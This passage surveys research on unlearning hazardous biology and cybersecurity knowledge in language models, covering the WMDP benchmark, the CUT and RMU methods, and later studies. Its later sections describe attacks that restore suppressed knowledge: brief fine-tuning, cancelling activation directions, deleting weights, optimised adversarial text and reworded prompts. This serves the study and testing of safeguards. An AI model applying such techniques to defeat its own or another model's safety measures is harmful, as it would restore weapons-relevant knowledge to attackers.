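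Knowledge could fall in this middle band as a precursor, component or neighbour of something dangerous. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible, for example, is a precursor to developing new viruses. A cyberweapon has components, such as a payload and a means of infection, and the questions cover those used mainly for attack. In chemistry, the hazard varies widely within a single topic, so the writers chose questions near the boundary of what they considered sensitive. They mostly avoided defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because removing it would make a model less useful to people preventing harm.

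At least two experts from different organisations checked each WMDP question. The team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two further experts screened each biology and chemistry question. Lawyers then reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls. Developing the questions cost more than $200,000.

The approach works only if a model that loses the middle band also loses the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this on 122 biology questions that their screening had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning with CUT. This is useful evidence that the proxy works for biology, but both sets of questions came from the same writing process and threat model. The result therefore provides little evidence about a different kind of task, such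 as helping someone through a failed laboratory procedure. Li and colleagues report no such test for cybersecurity.

### What a score can show

Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The test software counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a model can't avoid a question by refusing it.

A rough way to read a score is to suppose that the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then

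score = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (score − 0.25)/0.75.

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 65.5% corresponds to knowing 54% of the answers, and 29.3% to knowing about 6%. A model that guessed every answer would score between about 22.8% and 27.2% in 95% of tests with 1,520 questions, and between roughly 21% and 29% on the 412 chemistry questions. The 25% baseline also assumes that the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Otherwise, a model that always chose the same letter could score higher. Three days after the release, the team corrected a fault in how it had randomised the order of the answers in the cybersecurity set.

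Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They add that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. The first claim is reasonable for an unaltered model, but it is much weaker after unlearning, because the method may only have suppressed the knowledge.

The WMDP paper acknowledges other limits. Many biology questions draw on open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may have memorised an answer without understanding it. The questions will also become outdated as threats change, and a good result on WMDP alone may give "a false sense of model safety".

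A later analysis, *SHRED* (2026), complicates the 25% target. It compared the correct answers with the text that the WMDP team supplied for unlearning. At least one longish keyword from the answer appeared in that text for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidental. A substantial share of the questions therefore depends on knowledge from outside the supplied text. The cybersecurity figure may be low partly because many of the questions involve interpreting code and packets, and their answers are unlikely to appear in any document. Li and colleagues intended their method to generalise from limited samples to a whole field. But if a model falls to 25% on questions that the supplied text doesn't cover, the method has disrupted more than the contents of that text.

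### CUT, the first version

CUT and RMU both change a model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, typically several thousand, for every token, which the next layer takes as its input. Gradient ascent and NPO instead act on the model's output probabilities.

Li and colleagues designed CUT to give the model the activations of a beginner. They fed the original model two prompts, "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a topic such as bioterrorism or penetration testing. They subtracted the expert activations from the novice activations to get a direction that was supposed to represent not knowing the topic. Training then pushed the model's activations on hazardous text along that direction.

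RMU drops the prompts and uses a random direction. The Center for AI Safety describes it as simpler than CUT, with similar performance. If a random direction works about as well as one meant to represent a novice, then representing a novice probably does not explain why CUT worked.

### RMU step by step

RMU starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and training alters the other.

The developer first picks a layer ℓ at which to read the activations. Training then changes only the MLP weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. Li and colleagues targeted the MLP blocks because they think a model encodes knowledge there. For Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model with 32 layers, they chose layer 7, so training altered layers 5, 6 and 7. Restricting the updates saves memory, which made it practical to apply unlearning to a model with 34 billion parameters.

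The software then draws a random vector with as many entries as an activation, each between 0 and 1, and rescales it to length 1. This vector, u, stays fixed throughout training. The target is c·u, where c is a constant the developer sets.

Next, the altered model reads a batch of hazardous text. Let h(t) be its activation at layer ℓ for token t, and let ‖v‖² be the sum of the squares of the numbers in a vector v. The forget loss is

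L_forget = average over tokens t of the forget text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖².

Making this smaller moves the activation of every hazardous token towards the same arbitrary point.

Both copies of the model also read a batch of ordinary text. With h₀(t) for the activation in the frozen copy, the retain loss is

L_retain = average over tokens t of the retain text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

It is zero when the altered model processes ordinary text exactly as before and grows as the two copies drift apart.

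The total is

L = L_forget + α × L_retain,

where α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary text. The software adjusts the chosen weights to reduce L and repeats the process with new batches, alternating between biology and cybersecurity when the developer wants to remove both.

A toy example with two-number activations shows how the terms trade off. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activation (3, −1) is at a squared distance of 3² + 9² = 90 from the target. If training moves the token to (5, 7), the squared distance falls to 2, and the forget loss drops by 88. Suppose the same weight change also shifts an ordinary token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1). The squared drift is 0.01, which adds 10 to the total loss when α = 1,000, so the total still falls by 78. A drift ten times as long would add 1,000 and raise the total, so training would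 avoid that weight change.

The right α varies greatly between models. For CUT, whose loss has the same structure, Li and colleagues chose an α of 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for the larger Yi-34B.

The forget loss can't fall below zero, so RMU avoids the problem that makes gradient ascent diverge. The layers after ℓ learned to work with activations that differ from one sentence to the next. If all hazardous text produces nearly the same activation, those layers receive little information about the question, so the model stops answering. But RMU doesn't change the weights of those layers or of the layers before ℓ − 2, so any hazardous knowledge stored there is still in the model. This is a reason to expect RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, even before any testing.

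### The text that defines the target

The model learns what counts as hazardous only from the two bodies of text, because these formulas don't define it. The choice of text therefore determines what the model loses.

The forget text for biology consists of papers from the biomedical database PubMed, including those the experts had used to write the questions. Li and colleagues did not train on the questions themselves, but questions drawn from the training papers still make an easier test than questions from the field at large. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub with search terms such as "firewall bypass". They had a language model rate how much detailed offensive content each passage contained and kept only those that scored at least 9 out of 10.

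They also collected retain text close to each subject, namely general biology papers and material on topics such as databases and operating systems. CUT worked better without it, because training on similar text tended to bring the unlearned knowledge back, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. This protects general knowledge but gives the model few examples of harmless virology to contrast with the dangerous kind.

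### What the method removed

The fullest results in the first release are for CUT on two open-weight chat models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Li and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of dozens of academic subjects, and fluency with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations on a scale up to 10. All scores below are percentages except those for MT-Bench.

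| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after CUT | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
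| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

In its launch statement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety claimed that CUT reduced performance on WMDP to random chance. This is strictly true of only one of the four scores, Zephyr's on cybersecurity. The other three are a few points above chance, though still far below their levels before unlearning.

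Most of the damage does not show in the average MMLU score. Both models fell to about chance on MMLU's virology questions, which cover introductory material that a nurse or student might need. Yi lost 38 points on computer security and 15 on college computer science. Li and colleagues describe CUT as preserving college computer science, but their supporting chart shows only Zephyr, which lost three points. They acknowledge that the method removes too much in virology and computer security.

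RMU's main results were similar on the revised questions. After RMU, Zephyr, Yi and a third model, Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral, scored roughly 28% to 34% on biology and cybersecurity, and each model's MMLU score fell by only about one to two points.

Li and colleagues also tried CUT and RMU on three harmless subjects from MMLU, using textbooks as the forget text, so the two methods can be compared directly on Zephyr.

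| Subject to forget | Score on it: before / CUT / RMU | Closely related subject: before / CUT / RMU | All of MMLU: before / CUT / RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 / 22.2 / 27.0 | Mathematics: 34.6 / 33.5 / 29.2 | 58.6 / 56.6 / 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 / 22.9 / 27.8 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 / 32.4 / 37.0 | 58.6 / 50.8 / 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 / 29.0 / 27.3 | Econometrics: 45.6 / 36.8 / 41.2 | 58.6 / 56.1 / 55.0 |

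Neither method is clearly better. Both cut the model's jurisprudence score by about half while removing law. Jurisprudence and law are perhaps too close to separate cleanly, but dangerous virology is at least as close to ordinary virology.

The three older methods in the comparison did much worse on Zephyr. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, lowered the biology score only to 59.5% but also lowered MMLU to 45.2% and MT-Bench to 1.00, the lowest possible score. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, reached 55.2% on biology and 41.5% on MMLU. The figures for SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget set, are inconsistent. One table in the first release gives it a respectable 7.09 on MT-Bench and another gives 1.43.

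These baselines were not strong on this task. SCRUB and SSD came from image classification, and Li and colleagues note that SCRUB is known to do badly without most of the relevant training examples, which nobody had here. NPO did not appear until the following month. The comparison shows that CUT beat the methods available in early 2024, but it does not show whether changing activations is better than changing output probabilities.

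### Why chemistry stayed in

Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity but used the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they were unsure whether the reduction in risk would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They give no figures for this judgement, but it is plausible because a large share of the chemistry set is general knowledge, and a model that had forgotten the basic properties of common substances would be of little use to a chemist.

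They had similar doubts about cybersecurity, because defenders need to know most of what attackers know. A model could, by contrast, forget the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at medicine. They concluded that the biology part of WMDP may be the most useful for reducing risk through unlearning, and that the cybersecurity part is better suited to measurement.

### The authors' own attempts to get the knowledge back

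Li and colleagues checked in three ways whether CUT left hidden knowledge in the model. The first used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. This is evidence against the simplest kind of masking, in which the model computes the answer internally but does not output it. It does not rule out unused knowledge in the weights, because a probe can only detect what the model computes while processing the question.

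For the second test, Li and colleagues used GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They ran it on Yi with one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search made the original model comply in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one high-end graphics processor. The contrast is large, but it comes from two prompts and one form of attack, and they call the experiment qualitative.

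The third test was further training, and CUT failed it. The team applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr derives, and then trained it on cybersecurity text from their own collection until the loss levelled off. Its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Their appendix describes the text as the harmless retain set in one place and as the forget set in another. If it was the retain set, an attacker would need no hazardous material to reverse the unlearning. The team did not repeat this test with RMU, though other researchers later ran much tougher tests on RMU.

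The launch statement nevertheless claimed that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether", unlike safeguards that teach a model to refuse. That same month, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #32* that fine-tuning could recover the knowledge and that CUT therefore did not reduce the risk from open-weight models. The newsletter's description fits the evidence better. When knowledge returned after further training, the model may have relearned it from the new text, or it may have kept the knowledge and merely stopped using it, and the experiment could not show which had happened.

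### Unlearn first, then serve

Li and colleagues designed their method for models that stay on a company's servers. The provider would train a model, make it unlearn the hazardous fields, and only then open it to the public. Unlearning was supposed to leave the model unable to answer hazardous questions even if someone got round its refusals. Refusal training alone leaves the knowledge available to anyone with a working jailbreak.

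The provider would also keep the original model and offer it to approved users, such as virologists, security professionals and people who test models for dangerous behaviour. Li and colleagues compare this to OpenAI's practice of giving some outside testers access to versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails. The provider would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend, as banks do, and maintain two versions of each model. The arrangement addresses the complaint that unlearning harms defenders, at least for those who qualify for access, though a student taking an introductory virology course presumably would not.

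The Center for AI Safety proposed that providers repeat unlearning after each customer fine-tuning run, before making the resulting model available, because fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back. No published experiment tested this. It would add a training run for every customised model. Unlearning also lowered measured performance on neighbouring subjects, so repeating it could remove some of the knowledge a legitimate biology company had paid to add.

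Li and colleagues make no equivalent proposal for open-weight models. They accept that someone with the weights can reintroduce the knowledge "trivially", and they suggest removing hazardous knowledge from a pretrained model before release mainly so that models built on it don't retain that knowledge by accident. They also suggest using WMDP without unlearning, by sending any model that scores above some threshold to human experts for closer examination.

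### What they released and what they held back

The Center openly published the questions, the code and most of the text, with the repository under the permissive MIT licence. Other researchers could download the cybersecurity forget text, both sets of retain text and the textbook passages for law, physics and economics. Some downloads required a password, which the Center listed next to the link in the repository. The Center also published notebooks with the exact settings for RMU, and the unlearned versions of Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral.

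The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) kept the 122 most sensitive biology questions private and required researchers to request the biology forget text through an online form. That text consists of published papers, but a single file of the ones most relevant to biological weapons is more convenient than the literature it came from. The restriction also meant that anyone who wanted to repeat the biology experiment needed CAIS's cooperation. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face later listed the biology text as a dataset of about 24,500 entries, alongside about 1,000 for cybersecurity.

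The three unlearned models are research checkpoints. Academics and staff of the Center and its partners made them by altering other companies' open-weight models, and neither 01.AI nor Mistral replaced its own release with them. One of the paper's many authors listed an affiliation with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, but the experiments used no xAI model.

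## Tests that brought the knowledge back, 2024 to 2025

When further training undid CUT, the Center for AI Safety could not tell whether the model had learned the material again or had kept it all along. Between June 2024 and June 2025, several groups ran experiments that could distinguish between the two. Most were relearning tests, which involve training an unlearned model a little further and measuring how much of the lost knowledge returns. Much of it returned in models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, which persuaded many researchers that these methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

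### Relearning from text without the answers

The simplest relearning test trains the model on the forgotten text itself, which makes the result hard to interpret. Lynch and colleagues retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, but those books directly answer some of their test questions, so the model could have done well just by learning the answers again.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues avoided this by retraining on related text that does not contain the answers. Their tester can train the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

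In an experiment on the TOFU benchmark, researchers used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten invented authors. They then retrained it on questions about those authors that left out one book by each. Before unlearning, the model could name *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning it answered "Tensor Law", and after retraining it gave the right title again. In a similar experiment, Llama 2 7B answered "Emily" instead of Hermione Granger after unlearning, but gave the right name after retraining on Harry Potter passages that never mention her. Retraining recovered the missing title or name in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light, but recovery was harder after longer unlearning.

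The experiment on hazardous knowledge used Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. Hu and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on general background from public articles, then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. With gradient ascent as the unlearning method, the average grade was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after retraining. The table gives their results on Zephyr for a form of unlearning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The original model scored 5.92.

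| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on public text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These grades are weaker evidence than multiple-choice scores, because GPT-4 may give high marks to a fluent answer that a biologist would mark wrong. But the unlearned models' answers were almost useless, and training the models on a little general text brought their grades close to what they had been before unlearning.

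A small experiment with lists of first names suggests why this works. Most unlearning losses lower the probability of each token given the ones before it, which does not necessarily break the association between them. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on lists in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", made it unlearn them, and retrained it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model began to produce the pair again. After the longest retraining, it did so in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if three times, and never if only once.

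Retraining easily restored the RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences with the forgotten content. Testers relying on just one of these measures would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

It is less clear what the retraining text needs to have in common with the forgotten text. Hu and colleagues found that related text worked better, and a later benchmark called BLUR, which ranked texts by how close they were in subject, gave the same result. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's sets of text differ in size, so models had received different amounts of training. Once they equalised the number of training steps and used each model's best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even *Lorem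 ipsum* filler worked about as well as text about the characters.

Their explanation is that sentence form matters more than subject. On TOFU, training on questions that ask for other authors' names restored the forgotten authors' names better than training on other facts about the forgotten authors. This strengthens the case that unlearning suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it, since neither filler text nor other authors' names contain the answer.

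### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Unlearning was supposed to change a model more deeply than refusal training does. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, using three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was the RMU checkpoint published by the Center for AI Safety. They trained the other two themselves, one using NPO with a retain term and the other using DPO to make it refuse questions on the WMDP subjects. They could read and change the weights and activations, and they also had the original model or an equivalent.

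| Test (scores in %) | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, no attack | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After training on ten retain-set examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After cancelling a direction in the activations | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| With optimised text before each question | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| After deleting selected weights | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
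| MMLU, no attack | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Before any attack, refusal training lowered the biology score slightly more than RMU did, even though the test ignores refusals. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold answers and isn't expected to erase knowledge, so a score near 25% on WMDP is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

The study's best-known result used only ten examples. Łucki and colleagues call them unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, which is slightly overstated, because WMDP's retain text for biology covers neighbouring parts of the subject. Still, the RMU model then answered about 400 more of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, and ten examples can hardly have contained all those answers. General ability fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

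Some of the other attacks involved no training, so they could not have taught the models any biology. The most effective one cancelled the direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations at each layer. It raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, about the same as the original model's. RMU pushes all hazardous text towards a single fixed point, which may be why a simple correction reverses it so well. Deleting less than 1% of the RMU model's weights also restored much of its score.

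The optimised text is the attack most like an ordinary jailbreak because it changes only what the model reads, although finding it required access to the weights. Li and colleagues had failed to break CUT using the original search, GCG. A modified version worked on RMU, so the earlier failure was weak evidence that such text did not exist. But in conversation the attacked model often gave wrong and overconfident answers, so its multiple-choice score overstates how much help an attacker would get.

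NPO held up best against all four attacks, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. It also lowered the MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU. The two models are not entirely comparable, because they trained the NPO model on questions that GPT-4 had written from the WMDP papers, while the Center had trained the RMU model on the papers themselves. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology because the original model's cybersecurity score was too close to the unlearned models' scores for reliable comparisons.

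### Training on some facts and testing on others

A simple relearning test lacks a good baseline. If a model regains its old score after 50 training steps, that might be quick for a model that had lost the knowledge or slow for one in which the knowledge was only suppressed, and the tester usually has no other model to compare it with. Training for longer does not help, because the model then learns the answers from the training text.

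Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using independent facts, so that knowing some does not help anyone guess the rest. They list Roger's affiliation as Anthropic but note that he did the work at Redwood Research, so the paper does not show that Anthropic tried unlearning on its own models.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and imagine that the answer could have been either. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights should give no clue to which answer was in the training data. In symbols, with θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer,

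I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

The developer first makes the model unlearn a set of independent facts. A tester then splits the set at random into two groups, T and V, trains the model on T and tests it on V. If unlearning only suppressed the facts, training on T should bring back the answers to V as well. If unlearning removed them, training on T cannot restore V, because T contains no information about it. The tester can therefore train the model hard without teaching it the answers to V.

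In this example, which uses invented numbers, two unlearned models start from the same original. Model A still has the facts but suppresses them, and model B has lost them. All the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Accuracy on V (all figures invented) | Original model | Model A: suppressed | Model B: removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80% | 29% | 27% |
| After retraining on V itself | 98% | 97% | 96% |
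| After retraining on T only | 82% | 76% | 28% |

Models A and B look alike before retraining. A simple retest on V doesn't distinguish them either, because A recalls the answers and B learns them, but retraining on T does.

Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate,

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training).

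The rate is 93% (76/82) for invented model A and 34% (28/82) for invented model B. A model that knows nothing would still have a rate of about 30% (25/82) from guessing alone.

The experiments mostly used Llama 3 8B and compared gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Three of the datasets cover things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions and skill-testing questions removed. T had 628 questions and V had 157. The main results include only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were supposed to keep.

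The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets, so most of the knowledge had survived unlearning. The abstract describes this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both had the same retraining. The rate also includes lucky guesses. If the retrained original scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 70%, which closes about 83% of the gap between guessing and the original's score.

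Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep had dropped to 25%, but retraining on T still brought back much of what it was meant to forget. They also tested the Center for AI Safety's own RMU version of Zephyr and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

To check that the method detects suppressed knowledge, the researchers built a model that was certain to contain it. They taught the model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35%, even though the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Training on T raised it to 83%.

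A high recovery rate is strong evidence of suppression. A low rate is weaker evidence of removal because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on some facts would not reveal the others. The test also needs facts that can't be inferred from one another. It cannot easily show whether a model has lost a skill, such as writing code, and many of WMDP's cybersecurity questions test skills. It works better for biology, though a science whose facts are connected is harder to split into independent facts than a list of dates.

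### Fine-tuned facts behave differently

The results differed on the fourth dataset, which consists of made-up names and birth years that the model had learned in a short fine-tuning run. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%, not much above what guessing would produce. A control model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so the facts were independent. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers therefore seem to have removed most of this knowledge.

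Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about its invented authors. A method could remove that knowledge and still only suppress hazardous knowledge that the model learned from many documents during pretraining. Fine-tuning gives TOFU its great advantage, a comparison model that takes little compute to train, but it may also make the unlearning task easier.

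But this evidence comes from one dataset, and experiments on TOFU itself suggest the opposite. Hu and colleagues recovered forgotten book titles there, and Yoon, Hong and colleagues recovered forgotten names by training on the names of different authors, a design close to Deeb and Roger's. Fine-tuned facts are perhaps easier to remove, but light unlearning can still leave them in place.

### Attacks through prompts alone

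All these testers could train the model or look inside it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much that access matters. The team, which included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B Instruct unlearn WMDP's biology text. They then ran five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the activations or weights. The table gives the best result from each kind of attack against the best version of each model. The fluency column shows the MT-Bench score out of 10.

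| Method | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising (RepNoise) | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
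| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect (PB&J) | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |

Prompt attacks added at most 14 points, while tampering raised every model except TAR's to at least 57%. The TAR model often produced text that wasn't fluent, so its resistance was of little use. Che and colleagues also found that 16 steps of further training were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning methods.

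The low scores under prompt attacks are only lower bounds, because a tester can never try every prompt. Jang, Hossain and colleagues showed this in June 2025 in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested the same eight methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They could see the models' answers and the scores behind them but could not change the weights. They reworded the WMDP biology questions and used a small version of MMLU to check that the models were still generally capable.

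The results differed sharply between methods. Models treated with RMU, RR and PB&J barely changed in accuracy and kept their general ability. Those treated with TAR, gradient difference, RepNoise and RMU with latent adversarial training also held up, but they had lost general ability, which may partly explain why. ELM failed when one simple change to the prompt, which required no access to the weights, raised its accuracy from around 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr. The five prompt attacks that Che and colleagues ran on Llama 3 had raised ELM's accuracy by at most 14 points. The models were different, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a fixed list of attacks.

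Some of RMU's low score came from malformed answers. Only 40% of the model's replies were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang, Hossain and colleagues gave the remaining replies the 25% expected from guessing, for an overall score of 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 = 31%. Taking whichever of the four letters the model scored highest gave much the same accuracy, so the malformed replies were not simply hiding correct answers. Linear probes also found nothing useful inside the RMU model.

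The prompting study shows that RMU's suppression is hard to undo with simple rewordings, which is a useful property, but it can't show that the knowledge is gone. Its conclusion that RMU achieves robust removal of knowledge goes too far, because Łucki and colleagues had already restored an RMU model's score with ten examples, and in one attack without changing its weights.

### What suppression is worth

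The usual reply to the relearning tests is that outsiders can't retrain a model that stays on its developer's servers. This is fair because Li and colleagues designed RMU for that setting. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their tester had more access than RMU's designers assumed. The evidence that RMU works against people who can only send prompts is fairly good, although the optimised text that broke it shows that prompts that can defeat it exist.

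A model can be open to retraining even if its developer keeps the weights private. Hu and colleagues count fine-tuning services as a route for their attack, and Che and colleagues add that the weights might leak. Che and colleagues also found that tampering attacks help predict how well a model will resist prompt attacks its developer has not tried. Further training usually recovered more of the removed knowledge than the best prompt attack did, so it gives a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve. Developers who never intend to release the weights therefore also have a reason to run these tests.

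These tests suggest that unlearning gives a served model one more layer of defence, but not obviously a better one than refusal training. In the tests by Łucki and colleagues, refusal training lowered the WMDP score as much as unlearning did, and optimised text recovered slightly less knowledge from the refusal-trained model than from the RMU model. RMU hid answers better from someone reading the intermediate layers, but a chat user can't read those. Hu and colleagues note that prompt filters would be a simple defence against their attack and that an attacker might then need a jailbreak as well. However, the direct comparison between unlearning and refusal training comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and unlearning hurt general ability less.

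Suppression could also be worthwhile because it makes attacks harder. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only making information hard enough to reach, not removing it. They still prefer to test for removal because developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks. Shankar and colleagues describe suppression as a defence whose guarantees hold only against the kind of adversary the testers had in mind. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for comparing unlearned models with retrained ones, but still treats tests of a model's output as useful for measuring what leaks to someone who can only ask questions.

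Some unlearning methods make the knowledge harder to recover than others. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model unlearned with a new method needed 820 training steps to recover 90% of its original performance, compared with 290 for a version of NPO. Both are small amounts of training compared with building a model from scratch. The need for retraining may stop a casual user who has never trained a model, but a determined group could hire someone with that experience.

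Of these replies, only the cost argument applies to open-weight models. Their users can change the weights, so server protections and good results under prompting offer little assurance. The cost argument is also weakest here, because one person can undo the unlearning and post the restored model for others to download. Newer versions of RMU had not changed this by 2026. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining of Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 points after RMU and by 30 points after a variant called Adaptive RMU. Some other models in that study recovered little, but unlearning had already badly damaged their general abilities.

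## Shared code: the OpenUnlearning framework from February 2025

By early 2025, researchers had several unlearning benchmarks, each with its own data, scripts and scores. Testing a method on a second benchmark meant rewriting much of its code, so many methods had results on only one. OpenUnlearning, an open-source framework from February 2025, runs the main methods on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books) with the same software. Its developers also used it to check whether common measures of forgetting are reliable, but they ran that check only on TOFU's data about invented authors, so it provides little evidence about hazardous knowledge.

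### Why published results were hard to compare

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the problem. RMU was implemented only for WMDP. NPO had one formulation for TOFU and another for MUSE. UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the token it should forget, had no version for any of the three benchmarks. Anyone who wanted to compare RMU with NPO on TOFU had to adapt RMU themselves, and if it then did badly, readers couldn't tell whether the method or the adaptation was at fault.

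The same name could even refer to different procedures. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned their model to make it forget Harry Potter. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a different method under the same name. This version leaves the model's weights unchanged and, each time the model generates a token, lowers the probability of the tokens favoured by a second copy overtrained on the forget set.

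Groups also disagreed about when to stop training. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues had reported the best result each method reached after any update. Lee and colleagues stopped once a full pass through the data left the model worse than a retrained model on retained material, or after ten passes if that never happened. Zhang's rule makes gradient ascent look much better because it captures the method's brief peak.

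### MUSE and its six requirements

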